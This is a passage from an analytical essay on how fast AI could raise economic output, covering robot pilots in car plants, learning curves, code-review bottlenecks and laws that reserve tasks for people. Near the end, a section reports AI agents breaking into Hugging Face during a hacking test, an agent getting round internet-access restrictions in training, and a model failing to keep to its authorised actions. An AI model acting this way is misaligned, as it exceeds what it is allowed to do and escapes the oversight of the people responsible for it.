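The Figure 02 pilot has the most published data. In ten or eleven months, the robot worked for about 1,250 hours and placed more than 90,000 parts, or about one every 50 seconds. Carmakers publish almost no direct comparisons with human workers, so it is unclear how this pace compares, but the general view is that humans are still faster (Carscoops, *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*, 2026). The robot did only one task, behind extra safety barriers, while the people around it moved between tasks and dealt with problems. According to Centrum.cz, humanoids slow down or stop when a part or its position changes.

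BMW has since expanded its tests, and eWeek's *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* (2026) points out that the tests also depend on the factory's data and computer systems. Renault wants ten humanoids at work by the end of 2026 and 350 a year later, even though it considers human dexterity and quick decisions irreplaceable.

Figure, which makes the BMW robots, reports that its robots completed 56% of household tasks, such as folding towels and making beds, in 30 homes they had never seen. A version not trained on the company's dataset of human behaviour completed 9%. The robots would probably fail less often in a factory, because a workstation varies far less than homes do, but a production line could not operate with a failure rate anywhere close to 44%.

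Idle time also makes these robots a worse investment. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot would pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock and replaced a worker who costs $30 an hour. The BMW robot ran for only about 16% of the hours in its eleven-month pilot. At that rate, payback would take nearly nine months. According to a study cited by Centrum.cz, the robots now cost at least 2.2 million Czech crowns (roughly $100,000), which would raise the payback time to about two and a half years. These figures assume that the robot works as fast as a person and needs no supervision. A robot may be able to work more hours than it did in the pilot, but nobody has yet published evidence that a humanoid has paid for itself on a production line.

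### What good management is worth

The best evidence on managing a plant comes from a randomised trial in India, *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013), which gave free management consulting to large textile firms near Mumbai. The 17 firms had about 270 employees each and 28 plants in total. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India* describes dirty, disorganised factory floors and yarn kept without a proper storage system. Oil stains, broken threads and wrong colours were so common that 19% of the factory workforce did nothing but check and mend cloth.

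Consultants first spent about 15 days in each plant. They measured its output, quality, stock and energy use, then gave its managers a detailed analysis with recommendations. Eleven randomly chosen firms also got four months of help carrying out the recommendations, about 15 days a month per plant. The consultants worked on 38 practices that are standard in American, European and Japanese factories. Plants began to keep the floor tidy, record each defect by type, review the records every day, maintain machines before they broke down, and link pay to performance.

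Defects fell by about half in the plants that got this help, and productivity rose by 17% in the first year. Profits rose by an estimated $325,000 per plant per year. Within three years, the firms that got help had also opened more plants than the comparison firms.

The comparison plants had also received the analysis and recommendations, so the 17% gain came mostly from the months of help on the factory floor, on top of any gain from the written advice alone. An AI that inspected a factory's data and wrote an excellent report would do what the consultants did for the comparison group. To match the full treatment, it would also have to get supervisors to fill in the defect log every day and persuade a sceptical owner that the log was worth the trouble. Many owners already knew about the most common practices but doubted they would be profitable.

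Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned to the plants nine years after the experiment (*Do Management Interventions Last?*, 2020). The original plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but were still well ahead of the comparison plants. Firms had copied many practices to their other plants, but few practices had spread between firms. Two of the most common reasons for dropping a practice were that a manager had left and that the directors had no time.

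AI should have an advantage here, because it does not resign and can read a defect log every night for nine years. But current agents have not shown they can keep up a routine. Luna, the AI in charge of the San Francisco shop, had to be reminded of its own lateness policy, and a factory has far more such rules. The Indian result also comes from plants that lacked very basic practices. A well-run factory would gain much less from the same advice, so its further growth depends on improving the process itself.

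### Learning by doing

Factories get better at making a product as they make more of it, which economists call learning by doing. The engineer Theodore Wright described the pattern in 1936 for aircraft. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) uses the standard formula, which we can write as

c = c₀ × (z ÷ z₀)^(−α)

Here z is the total number of units made so far, c is the cost of making one more, and c₀ is the cost when the total was z₀. The exponent α (alpha) determines how fast the cost falls as the total grows. Each time the total doubles, the cost falls by the fraction 1 − 2^(−α), known as the learning rate. An α of 0.32 gives a learning rate of 20%.

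Suppose the battery company has made 10,000 cells, each now costs $50, and the learning rate is 20%. If it keeps making 10,000 cells a month, costs fall like this:

| Total cells made | Months from now | Cost per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | $50.00 |
| 20,000 | 1 | $40.00 |
| 40,000 | 3 | $32.00 |
| 80,000 | 7 | $25.60 |
| 160,000 | 15 | $20.48 |
| 320,000 | 31 | $16.38 |
| 640,000 | 63 | $13.11 |

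The first 20% saving takes one month and the sixth takes 32 months, because each doubling needs twice as many cells as the one before. AI could shorten this by learning more from each batch. If it raised the learning rate to 30%, the company would reach a cost of $13.11 in about a year instead of more than five, but the plant would still have to make about 125,000 more cells first.

It is also uncertain whether costs fall because more units are made. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows that when production grows steadily, a cost that falls with output looks the same as one that falls with time. Suppose total production has doubled every two years and costs have fallen by 10.6% a year. If automation then made production double every six months, Wright's formula predicts that costs would fall by 36% a year. But if costs fall with time, for instance because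 outside research advances at its own pace, they would keep falling by 10.6% a year. It is hard to tell from past data which would happen.

*Learning by Doing* (Picker, 2012) summarises a study by Steven Levitt, John List and Chad Syverson of learning in a factory that makes nearly 200,000 cars a year. The average defect rate halved with each tenfold increase in the number of cars built, a fall of about 19% for each doubling. When the plant added a second shift, the new workers started with fewer defects than the first shift had started with. Absences made little difference to the defect rate. The same workstations tended to have the most defects on both shifts, although different people worked at them.

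So most of what the plant learned ended up in its equipment and procedures rather than in the memories of particular workers. A company could therefore replace the workers without losing most of those improvements. But the workers had helped to find them. Chicago Booth reports that workers and plant managers adjusted the line using what individual workers had learned on the job. A machine that replaced a worker would also have to notice that a bolt keeps going in crooked and get someone to change the fixture that holds it.

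### Tesla's robots and the fibreglass mat

In 2017, Tesla tried to automate a new production line to an unusual degree before it knew how to build the car well. It planned to make 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of the year, but made only about 2,400 in total in the last three months. The following spring, Elon Musk, the chief executive, said that the excessive automation had been his mistake and that humans were underrated. He said Tesla had removed a complicated network of conveyor belts that had not worked.

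One of Tesla's robots placed fibreglass mats on top of the battery packs, and it often failed to pick them up. Engineers worked on the robot for some time before anyone asked what the mats were for. The mats turned out to make no noticeable difference to noise in the car, so Tesla stopped fitting them. A better robot would have placed the useless mats more reliably, but to improve the process, an AI would have had to ask whether they were needed, which is harder than placing them.

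Tesla then built another assembly line in a large tent, with less automation and more manual work, and reached 5,000 cars in a week at the end of June 2018. It changed many other things in the same months, so adding workers may explain only part of the recovery. Still, Tesla had clearly created a bottleneck by removing people too early. People can work around a problem while engineers look for the cause, but a fixed machine stops, and the machines after it often stop too. The robots of 2018 could not adapt to what they saw. If newer robots can, automating early would be less risky.

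### Robots that build robots

If AI could do all three factory jobs, factories could build more factories without waiting for workers. Before then, Davidson and Hadshar predict in *The Industrial Explosion*, output would rise tenfold while AI directs human workers. An AI might watch through a camera and tell a new employee which valve to turn. The 17% gain in the Indian trial suggests how hard a tenfold rise would be. It would take nearly 15 successive gains of that size, and the plants in the trial had started from a very low standard. Much of the increase would therefore have to come from new equipment or from more people doing physical work. Binder thinks the number of factory workers might well rise during the early boom.

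In the next stage, robots replace the workers. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the factories could then copy themselves about once a year, assuming that AI does all the thinking. They consider how long a robot takes to earn what it cost to build, and how long the economy's physical capital takes to produce an equal amount of new capital. The second takes much longer, because robots also need buildings, mines and power stations. They think much smaller machines might eventually copy themselves within days or weeks.

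Binder's calculation uses US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from all the others. From these, he works out the fastest rate at which the whole set of industries could grow if it reinvested its output. His results depend on what he assumes:

| Assumption | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| Production methods of 2017 | about 1 year |
| Only half of output reinvested | 20 months |
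| Construction delays included | well under 2 years |
| No fossil fuels, at today's costs | closer to 2 years than 1 |
| Methods better suited to robots | 4 to 8 months |

The last row is the central estimate from his longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. This estimate allows for more intensive use of factories, cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and the most efficient production method from any period since 1947. For comparison, the world's stock of industrial robots grew by 9% in 2025. At that rate, the stock doubles every eight years.

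These figures don't describe the first years after human-level AI arrives. Today's economy makes many consumer goods but too few of the machine tools needed to build robots, so Binder expects the first doubling of total output to take several years. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two.

Construction time matters more as growth speeds up. If every new machine and building takes a year to finish, an economy that would otherwise double every 12 months doubles about every 19 months, and one that would otherwise double every six months doubles every 12. In the second case, the economy was half its present size a year ago, so the equipment arriving now is only half of what it could order today.

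According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, energy is the tightest limit on growth with current technology. The paper measures each industry's payback time, which is how long its equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself, including everything its suppliers need. If the payback time is T years and owners reinvest everything, the equipment takes at least 0.69 × T years to double. The rest of the economy can grow no faster than an industry it depends on. If power generation had a payback time of 18 months, for example, output would take at least about a year to double, however quickly robots could build robots. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* made a similar objection about factories that run on solar power.

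Binder is less worried about materials. Mining makes up only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its costs would barely slow growth. Oil is the only resource he expects to run short. But a particular material could still be scarce and have no good substitute. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculated that extracting today's supply of gold and silver from ordinary rock would cost more than the entire economy produces. The reader acknowledged that manufacturers would use less as prices rose, but electronics depend on gold. Davidson and Hadshar's side answered similar doubts about their own estimate by pointing out that it already includes current resource costs, and agreed that raw materials need a longer investigation.

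All these estimates also assume robots that can do any physical job in a factory. Binder argues that robots lack a capable controller, because people have done skilled work through remote-controlled arms since the 1940s, and that AI able to do every remote job could be that controller. The car-plant trials fit this view, because the humanoids had trouble mainly when something unexpected happened. But nobody has yet run a factory this way, and how long the missing technology would take to develop is a separate question from how fast finished factories could multiply. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* says that almost nobody works on such questions. It proposes choosing one technology, stating how many AI workers there are and what equipment they control, and estimating how long they would need to develop it.

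## Where does work pile up when AI takes over part of the process?

If the battery company doubled the speed of its coating machine and changed nothing else, coated sheets would pile up in front of the next machine. Work should pile up in the same way wherever AI speeds up one stage of a process and people still do the next. Software is the best place to look for this because AI already writes much of the code, people still decide what to build and do much of the checking, and software companies keep dated records of nearly every step.

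### From code to users

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The developers had adopted one of three kinds of AI tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; agents that a person supervises; and agents that work alone and hand over a finished change. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from one year earlier, because a developer from the same year might have been using AI without leaving a trace. They compared the two developers' weekly output about half a year after the adoption date.

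| Stage | Output with all three kinds of tool (without AI = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Enthusiasm for a new tool probably explains little of the rise in commits. Developers who adopted Docker, a popular tool without AI, were making only 23% more commits half a year later.

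The figure for releases is less certain than the one for commits. It adds a 10% gain among people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 to a 20% gain among people who adopted agents in 2025, and it includes nothing for agents that work alone, because they can't publish releases. The release comparison also leaves out most developers, because they had published nothing in the weeks before adoption. Counting releases may also understate progress, since a team that publishes once a month can put more into each version. The data cover only public projects, so they miss most of the software that companies write for themselves.

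Apple's App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. The number of new extensions for the Chrome browser more than doubled. But the total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not rise on Apple's, Google's or Chrome's store. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

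Demirer and colleagues can't tell from their data whether the additional apps are poor or people have no time to find and try them. A lack of time would be harder for AI companies to fix, because a better coding agent does not give people more hours to use apps. The figures also leave out improvements to existing apps, which may account for much of the useful work.

### Twice as many changes to check

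*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the internal records of one medium-sized software company, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to double their output within a year by using AI, and chose the number of pull requests merged into the company's code as the measure.

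The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44, and by the end AI had written about 90% of them. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. But they chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so AI may not have caused the whole increase. When He and colleagues compared developers only with coworkers in the same month, they estimated that AI raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level.

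Because the number of developers grew too, the company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests. The number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. This is how reviewing changed:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
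| A review by AI | 19% | 84% |

If we multiply the shares by the number of pull requests, people wrote comments on about two thirds more pull requests than before. The number of reviewers grew almost as much, and the typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. Careful reading therefore grew roughly as fast as the number of reviewers, and AI reviews or quick approvals covered the other pull requests.

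So far, this seems to have done the company no harm. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these crude checks would miss faults that nobody had noticed yet and code that will be hard to modify in three years. The company was also an unusually favourable case, with no limit on what developers could spend on AI.

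Volunteers who maintain public projects have also let more AI-written code through unread. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of such projects, reports that most pull requests made jointly by a person and AI closed without explicit review. These pull requests also closed faster than others. At He and colleagues' company, by contrast, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from first review to approval. A short wait can mean that nobody is checking, so waiting times alone are a poor guide to whether reviewers are keeping up.

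*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, the same as in early 2024. For those with visible AI involvement, the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so a few very active people probably account for it. The review rate fell below 30% for contributors the study calls fleet operators, who apparently run many agents at once, but it was only about 50% for the same kind of contributor before such agents existed.

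### Eight times the code, less than twice the progress

Anthropic is probably among the companies that use AI most heavily. According to its *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase in lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with the company's best model as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks that estimate was also somewhat too high.

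Yet in its September 2026 safety assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it had not seen AI cause a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress, and that the model was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers. Anthropic had reached a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 5 in July. METR's later study of the company may have found a speed-up close to a doubling, since Diario Popular's headline says that Anthropic was developing its models almost twice as fast.

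Work other than coding explains part of the difference. If writing code once took half of a project's time, even instant coding would only double the project's speed. Some of the additional code also does work that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to one class of errors, a job that the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but a company would gain more from four years of work on its most important project.

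However, people may not be the main limit at Anthropic, because AI research also depends on the supply of computing power. Anthropic's statement about its pace is consistent with people being the bottleneck, but it is not good evidence for this, both because computing power could be the limit and because the company is judging itself.

Anthropic expects a bottleneck if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, so, like the company in He and colleagues' study, it has AI review every proposed change. In a test on old code, Anthropic found that its AI reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai failures. This is a good result, because the company's engineers had missed those bugs, but most of them would still have got through.

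### Economists who use AI thank more assistants

Research assistants in economics clean data, write code and search the literature, all of which AI can now do quickly. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, looked for signs that AI was replacing them. The study uses 56,585 working papers, in which economists usually thank their assistants by name. It compares papers that disclose the use of AI with papers by the same economist that don't.

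Papers that disclosed AI use named 0.55 more assistants on average than other papers, which averaged 0.83. The whole difference came from papers whose authors used AI for work such as coding or data analysis. Authors who used it only for writing named no more assistants than before. At universities, central banks and similar institutions, the share of papers thanking any assistant stayed between 27% and 32% from 2022 to 2026, while the share disclosing AI use rose from zero to about one in six.

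Fourie suggests that economists take on larger studies when analysis takes less time. Suppose AI halves the time an assistant needs for each dataset, but the economist then uses three datasets instead of one. The assistant works 50% more hours. If this is common, AI can take over much of a job and still leave people with more work than before.

The comparison can't show that AI caused economists to use more help. An economist with an ambitious project may want both AI and assistants, and people who carefully record one may also record the other. Only 468 of the 7,243 papers in the main comparison disclosed any use of AI. Names in a footnote also don't reveal hours or pay, so assistants could be thanked as before but do less work on each paper.

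Whatever the cause, the papers that disclosed AI use were about a tenth longer, mostly because of longer appendices, which leaves more for reviewers to read. These reviewers are other researchers, and journals usually don't pay them. If economists submitted twice as many papers and each paper still needed three reviews, they would also have to write twice as many reviews. Otherwise editors would have to reject more papers unread, accept less thorough reviews or let AI do some of the reviewing, much as the software company did.

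### A lasting limit or a slow rearrangement?

These gaps between work done and results delivered could last as long as people do the remaining tasks. But they could also be temporary, because organisations take time to adapt to a new technology. When factories switched from steam to electricity, many owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The larger gains came later, when each machine had its own motor and engineers could arrange the floor in the order of the work. He and colleagues make a similar comparison with office computers, which brought gains only after companies had changed how they worked and trained their staff.

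Some of the software evidence is consistent with a delay between adopting AI and seeing its full effect. The company in their study took ten months to double its output, and the gain was larger for developers who had used AI for longer. AI raised output by 44% in projects begun since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. We would expect this difference if old code, like an old factory, had been laid out for an earlier technology, but the newer projects also used more modern programming tools. In the GitHub data, releases rose gradually after adoption, so half a year may have been too short to see the full effect.

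But much of what looks like learning may be the effect of better AI. Demirer and colleagues followed developers who took up Anthropic's coding agent in its first three weeks. Their gain in commits levelled off while the model stayed roughly the same, then rose sharply when Claude Opus 4.5 came out. For developers who had started using autocomplete in 2022, when the model behind it did not change, the gain did not grow. The study by He and colleagues could not separate the effect of practice from that of better models, because AI use at their company was rising steeply while the new models were coming out. So neither study shows that reorganisation by itself has produced much, although both cover a very short period compared with the decades that electrification took.

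The evidence for human bottlenecks is stronger, but it does not show that they will last. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next, so more code is a very poor substitute for more reviewing. That estimate comes from autocomplete, which helps only with writing code. Supervised agents raised the number of pull requests by much more than the same model predicted, apparently because they also help with later stages. As AI takes over those stages, work piles up further along. At the company that doubled its output, work had piled up at review, and AI then took over much of the reviewing.

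Human bottlenecks therefore explain the results so far better than delay does, but the particular bottleneck has tended to change within a year or two. The hardest to move may be at the end of the process, where people have to decide which of many new products or papers deserve their attention. Better data over the next few years could settle much of this:

| What to measure | If organisations are still adjusting | If human tasks set a lasting limit |
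|---|---|---|
| Releases per developer several years after adopting AI | keep rising towards the increase in code | level off well below it |
| Output per person at companies founded since AI agents appeared | far above that of similar young companies before AI | only slightly above it |
| Serious faults in code that no person reviewed | stay rare, so companies can do without the human step | build up, so people have to return to reviewing |

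The comparison of young companies would be especially informative, because a new company has no old routines to rearrange. If companies built around AI from the start also write several times as much code but release only 30% more, delay in rearranging routines can't be the main reason for the gap.

AI models will keep improving in the meantime, which could also close the gap. Researchers could use timing to separate the effect of better models from that of reorganisation. If releases jump at many companies soon after a new model comes out, the model is probably the cause. If releases rise at each company a year or so after it reorganised, whichever model it was using, the company needed time to adjust.

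## Which tasks would people keep by law or by choice?

At the software company that doubled its output, AI took over much of the code review after a backlog built up. It couldn't have done so if a law, an insurer or the customers had required a human reviewer. How much such a requirement matters depends on how much human time it takes up as output grows. A requirement of one hour per company hardly matters, however many factories the company runs, but a requirement of one hour of a doctor's time per patient means that hospitals can treat no more patients than their doctors have hours.

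### Human directors

Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, requires every director to be a "natural person", meaning a human being rather than a company. California and Nevada have the same rule, according to California Corporate & Securities Law's *Why Your Next Director Might Not Be An LLC*. The UK's *Companies Act 2006* requires only that at least one director be human. If a company has no human director, the government can order it to appoint one within one to three months. The company and its officers commit an offence if they ignore the order. Parliament has also passed a rule requiring all directors to be human, with some exceptions, but it is in force only for limited purposes.

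These laws require a responsible person more than they require human work. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a company's business must be managed "by or under the direction of" its board, so AI could do the managing while the directors supervised. They would still need to pay attention, because courts can hold careless directors liable. Delaware protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from employees or carefully chosen experts. But the law describes these experts as persons, so a director who simply trusted an AI's report might not have that protection.

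If supervising a company takes two days a month, one full-time director could serve ten companies. The rule would not require more directors even if all ten grew a hundredfold.

Legislatures could also drop the requirement. Britain had no such rule before the 2006 Act (post for the University of Oxford Faculty of Law, 2017). Daeenabi argues in the *Hastings Law Journal* that American companies should be free to appoint AI directors.

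### Human inventors

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied for patents on a food container and a flashing emergency light, and named his AI system DABUS as the only inventor. A US appeals court ruled in 2022 that an inventor must be human, and the UK Supreme Court reached the same conclusion in 2023. Neither case settled how the law treats inventions that people make with AI's help. In November 2025, the US Patent and Trademark Office issued guidance that treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment. The test is whether a person conceived the invention, which means forming a definite and complete idea of it.

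A person named as the inventor on a patent must have helped think of the invention, as well as signing the paperwork. If an AI worked out the battery chemist's whole electrolyte and she only filed the papers, a patent in her name could be invalid. But patent offices rarely investigate who had an idea, so the problem would usually come up only if a competitor challenged the patent.

The company could also sell the cell without a patent and keep the recipe secret. That would be much harder for a drug, which is expensive to test and often cheap to copy. Investors might refuse to pay for the trials, although regulators protect new drugs from copies for some years even without a patent.

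### Approval of drugs and products

Drug regulators require evidence from trials, which need patients and doctors who are responsible for them, but they don't require a drug's discoverer to be human. AI could do much of the paperwork for both drug companies and regulators and leave an official to make the final decision, but the trials would still take time. Some rules also require a person to sign off. In the European Union, for example, a qualified person must certify each batch of a medicine, though one batch can supply many patients.

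*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives an example of why evidence from real use matters. Epic, a hospital software company, had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it partly relied on doctors' diagnoses.

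### Dismissals and medical decisions in California

On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed the No Robo Bosses Act, which takes effect in July 2027. According to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026), employers may not discipline or dismiss anyone based solely on the output of an automated system. If they rely "primarily" on the output, a term the law doesn't define, a person must corroborate the decision. If that person can't corroborate it, the employer may not use the output.

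The law requires some human work. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) says reviewers must bring their own evidence, but the law also lets them use the system's input data. When Luna, the AI running the San Francisco shop, dismissed a worker for lateness, a person could have met this standard by reading the attendance record.

The penalties are light. A violation may cost $500, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), though the state can also order the employer to take the worker back. Workers have no right to sue under the bill, according to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who introduced it. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) reports that the governor vetoed a broader bill in 2025 that also covered hiring, promotions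 and job assignments. Under the new law, an AI can still make those decisions alone. An employer can also replace its whole workforce with AI, although a companion law requires employers to state the cause of a mass layoff in the notice.

Two other new Californian laws could preserve more human work. One bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. The other stops lawyers from handing core work entirely to AI, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026). If AI prepared each medical case so well that the doctor needed three minutes instead of fifteen, a clinic could treat five times as many patients with the same doctors, but to treat more than that it would have to hire more doctors or have them review each case less carefully.

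| Rule | What a person must do | Human work grows with the number of |
|---|---|---|
| Human directors | supervise, and answer for the company | companies |
| Human inventors | conceive the invention | patented inventions |
| Drug approval | take part in trials, treat the patients, make the decision | drugs tested |
| California's law on dismissals | check the evidence | dismissals |
| California's law on medical judgement | decide on the treatment | patients |

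### Someone to hold responsible

An AI owns nothing and can't go to prison, so anyone it harms needs a person or company to hold responsible. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about discounted fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

A company with no employees can pay compensation if it has the money, but a new AI-run company may not have it. Its investors may want a founder with a reputation to lose, and its insurer may want a manager who has agreed to carry out certain checks. Regulators may want someone they can fine or ban from the industry. Andon Labs' founders took on part of this role for Luna's shop by signing the lease and guaranteeing the wages. A large deposit could satisfy some of these demands as well as a person could. There is little evidence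 of what investors and insurers will insist on, because so few companies are run by AI.

Responsibility also gives companies a reason to have people check AI's decisions, and we should expect these checks to last longest where a single error can be ruinous. Suppose an AI that places orders makes a $10,000 mistake in 1% of them, and a person who checks an order for $40 catches four mistakes in five. Each check prevents $80 in losses on average, so it is worth doing. If the AI improves until only 0.1% of orders go wrong, a check prevents only $8 in losses, and the company should stop checking. But if each mistake costs $1 million, a check prevents $800 in losses even at the lower error rate, so it is still worth doing.

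Narayanan and Kapoor think that requiring a person to approve every action would eliminate much of the benefit of automation. Either the person would approve actions without properly checking them, or a less careful competitor would win. At the software company, people came to review a smaller share of the code changes, which fits the first possibility. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer audits, automatic cut-offs and systems that alert a person when something unusual happens. They predict that a growing share of human work will be controlling AI and specifying what it should do.

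### Paying for a person

Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* points out that many customers pay a person to operate a coffee machine, even though machines already make excellent coffee. It also argues that parents probably wouldn't leave a small child with a robot, however competent, because children need affection. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, add that people still watch human chess players although computers play better. Restrepo's doubts about the value of the human touch are reasonable for a diagnosis, where people mainly want the right answer, but less convincing for chess, where the audience pays to see a person play.

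Staff may also prefer a human boss, but they often have little say. In an OECD survey that ITPro cites, 90% of American managers said they had at least one tool that automated part of management, compared with 40% in Japan. These figures show that employers will buy such tools, but not whether their staff like them.

Most of these preferences concern services that people receive face to face. A van maker, for example, doesn't mind whether a person or a machine chose the electrolyte in its batteries. Preferences therefore probably won't keep AI out of most laboratory and factory work, though there are exceptions, such as clinical trials that some patients will only join if they can talk to a doctor.

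Keeping some tasks for people could still affect total output. The economist Anton Korinek told Understanding AI that anything only humans could provide would become relatively more expensive, so it would make up more of the economy. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a case they find pessimistic, in which a quarter of all work is valuable only if people do it and the elasticity of substitution is one third. In that case, machines make everything else abundant, and all the workers move into the human quarter. Four times as much of that work gets done, and the abundance of everything else doubles the value of output on top of that, so total output rises eightfold.

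At 30% growth a year, an eightfold rise takes about eight years. So growth could be explosive for a while even in this case, if automation were that fast and workers could change jobs as quickly. But the calculation treats machine output as practically unlimited, so eightfold is the most this economy could gain from automation alone.

### When AI exceeds its instructions

During a test of their hacking skills in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until late August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, an OpenAI agent got round restrictions on internet access during training. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI responded by pausing other training and tool use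 with its most capable models. According to Reuters, OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

The US government did less to slow AI down. It relied on what TechRadar calls a "morally binding" agreement that made the companies responsible for the safety of their own systems.

A pause of a few weeks only postpones automation. Caution would have a more lasting effect if it changed how companies build AI. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that developers who worry about AI acting on its own might deliberately make it less independent. People would then have to keep making the important decisions, even if AI could have learned to make them well.

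### Would competition wear the limits down?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because better AI does little until companies build products with it and other organisations change how they work, and each step takes time. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because safety limited how much each round of road testing could expand on the last. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for at most 3.5% of working hours. That figure is old, and some companies have moved much faster since. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue more generally, and again in AI as Normal Technology, that many of the limits lie outside the AI, so an AI could not remove them by improving itself.

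They accept that companies may race to cut corners, as American steamboat operators and meatpackers once did, but argue that such races ended when regulation made companies bear the cost of poor safety. Among self-driving car developers, the cautious Waymo leads, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its unit. These are only a few companies, though, and Waymo also had an early start and Google's money.

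Critics reply that rivals won't wait. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens argues that a gradual start doesn't make AI normal, and that the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks. Erdil and Besiroglu compare AI regulation to nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons but not stopped it. They also note that England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. Machines, workers and blueprints were smuggled out of the country anyway, and England repealed the bans by the 1840s.

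The English case only partly supports their argument, because the smuggling went on for some sixty years, and a ban that eventually fails can still delay growth for decades. But England was trying to keep machines from other countries. A country that restricts AI at home mostly holds itself back, so it has a stronger reason to lift the restrictions.

The two sides are partly discussing different kinds of competition. A national regulator can make every company in its market follow the same safety rules, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor. But it can't bind foreign governments, and Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave out military AI, where governments have the most to fear from falling behind. Even slow diffusion might not preserve much human work. According to a critic's post, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, Narayanan has described a future in which human chief executives could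 leave most or all of their big decisions to AI.

### Limits that hold everywhere

Suppose half the world economy restricts AI and keeps growing at 3% a year, while the other half grows at 30%. World growth is 16.5% at first. After ten years, the unrestricted half produces 91% of world output, and world growth is almost 28%. On these assumptions, restricting AI in only half the world economy mainly changes where growth happens. The restricted half would matter more if the other half depended on it for chips, machine tools or customers.

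Laws on dismissals and directors should barely slow growth even where they apply. Rules about who may work in a factory could drive the factory abroad. Most patients need medical care close to home, so it is harder to move, and a rule that reserves decisions for doctors would slow local healthcare whatever other countries did.

Drug approval and patent rules depend on where a company wants to sell its product or protect its invention, so it can't escape them by moving its laboratory. Most large markets require clinical trials, so approval could slow medical progress almost everywhere. It would have much less effect on industries whose products need little testing. Some people in every country also prefer human service, but this mostly limits what people consume rather than what laboratories discover.

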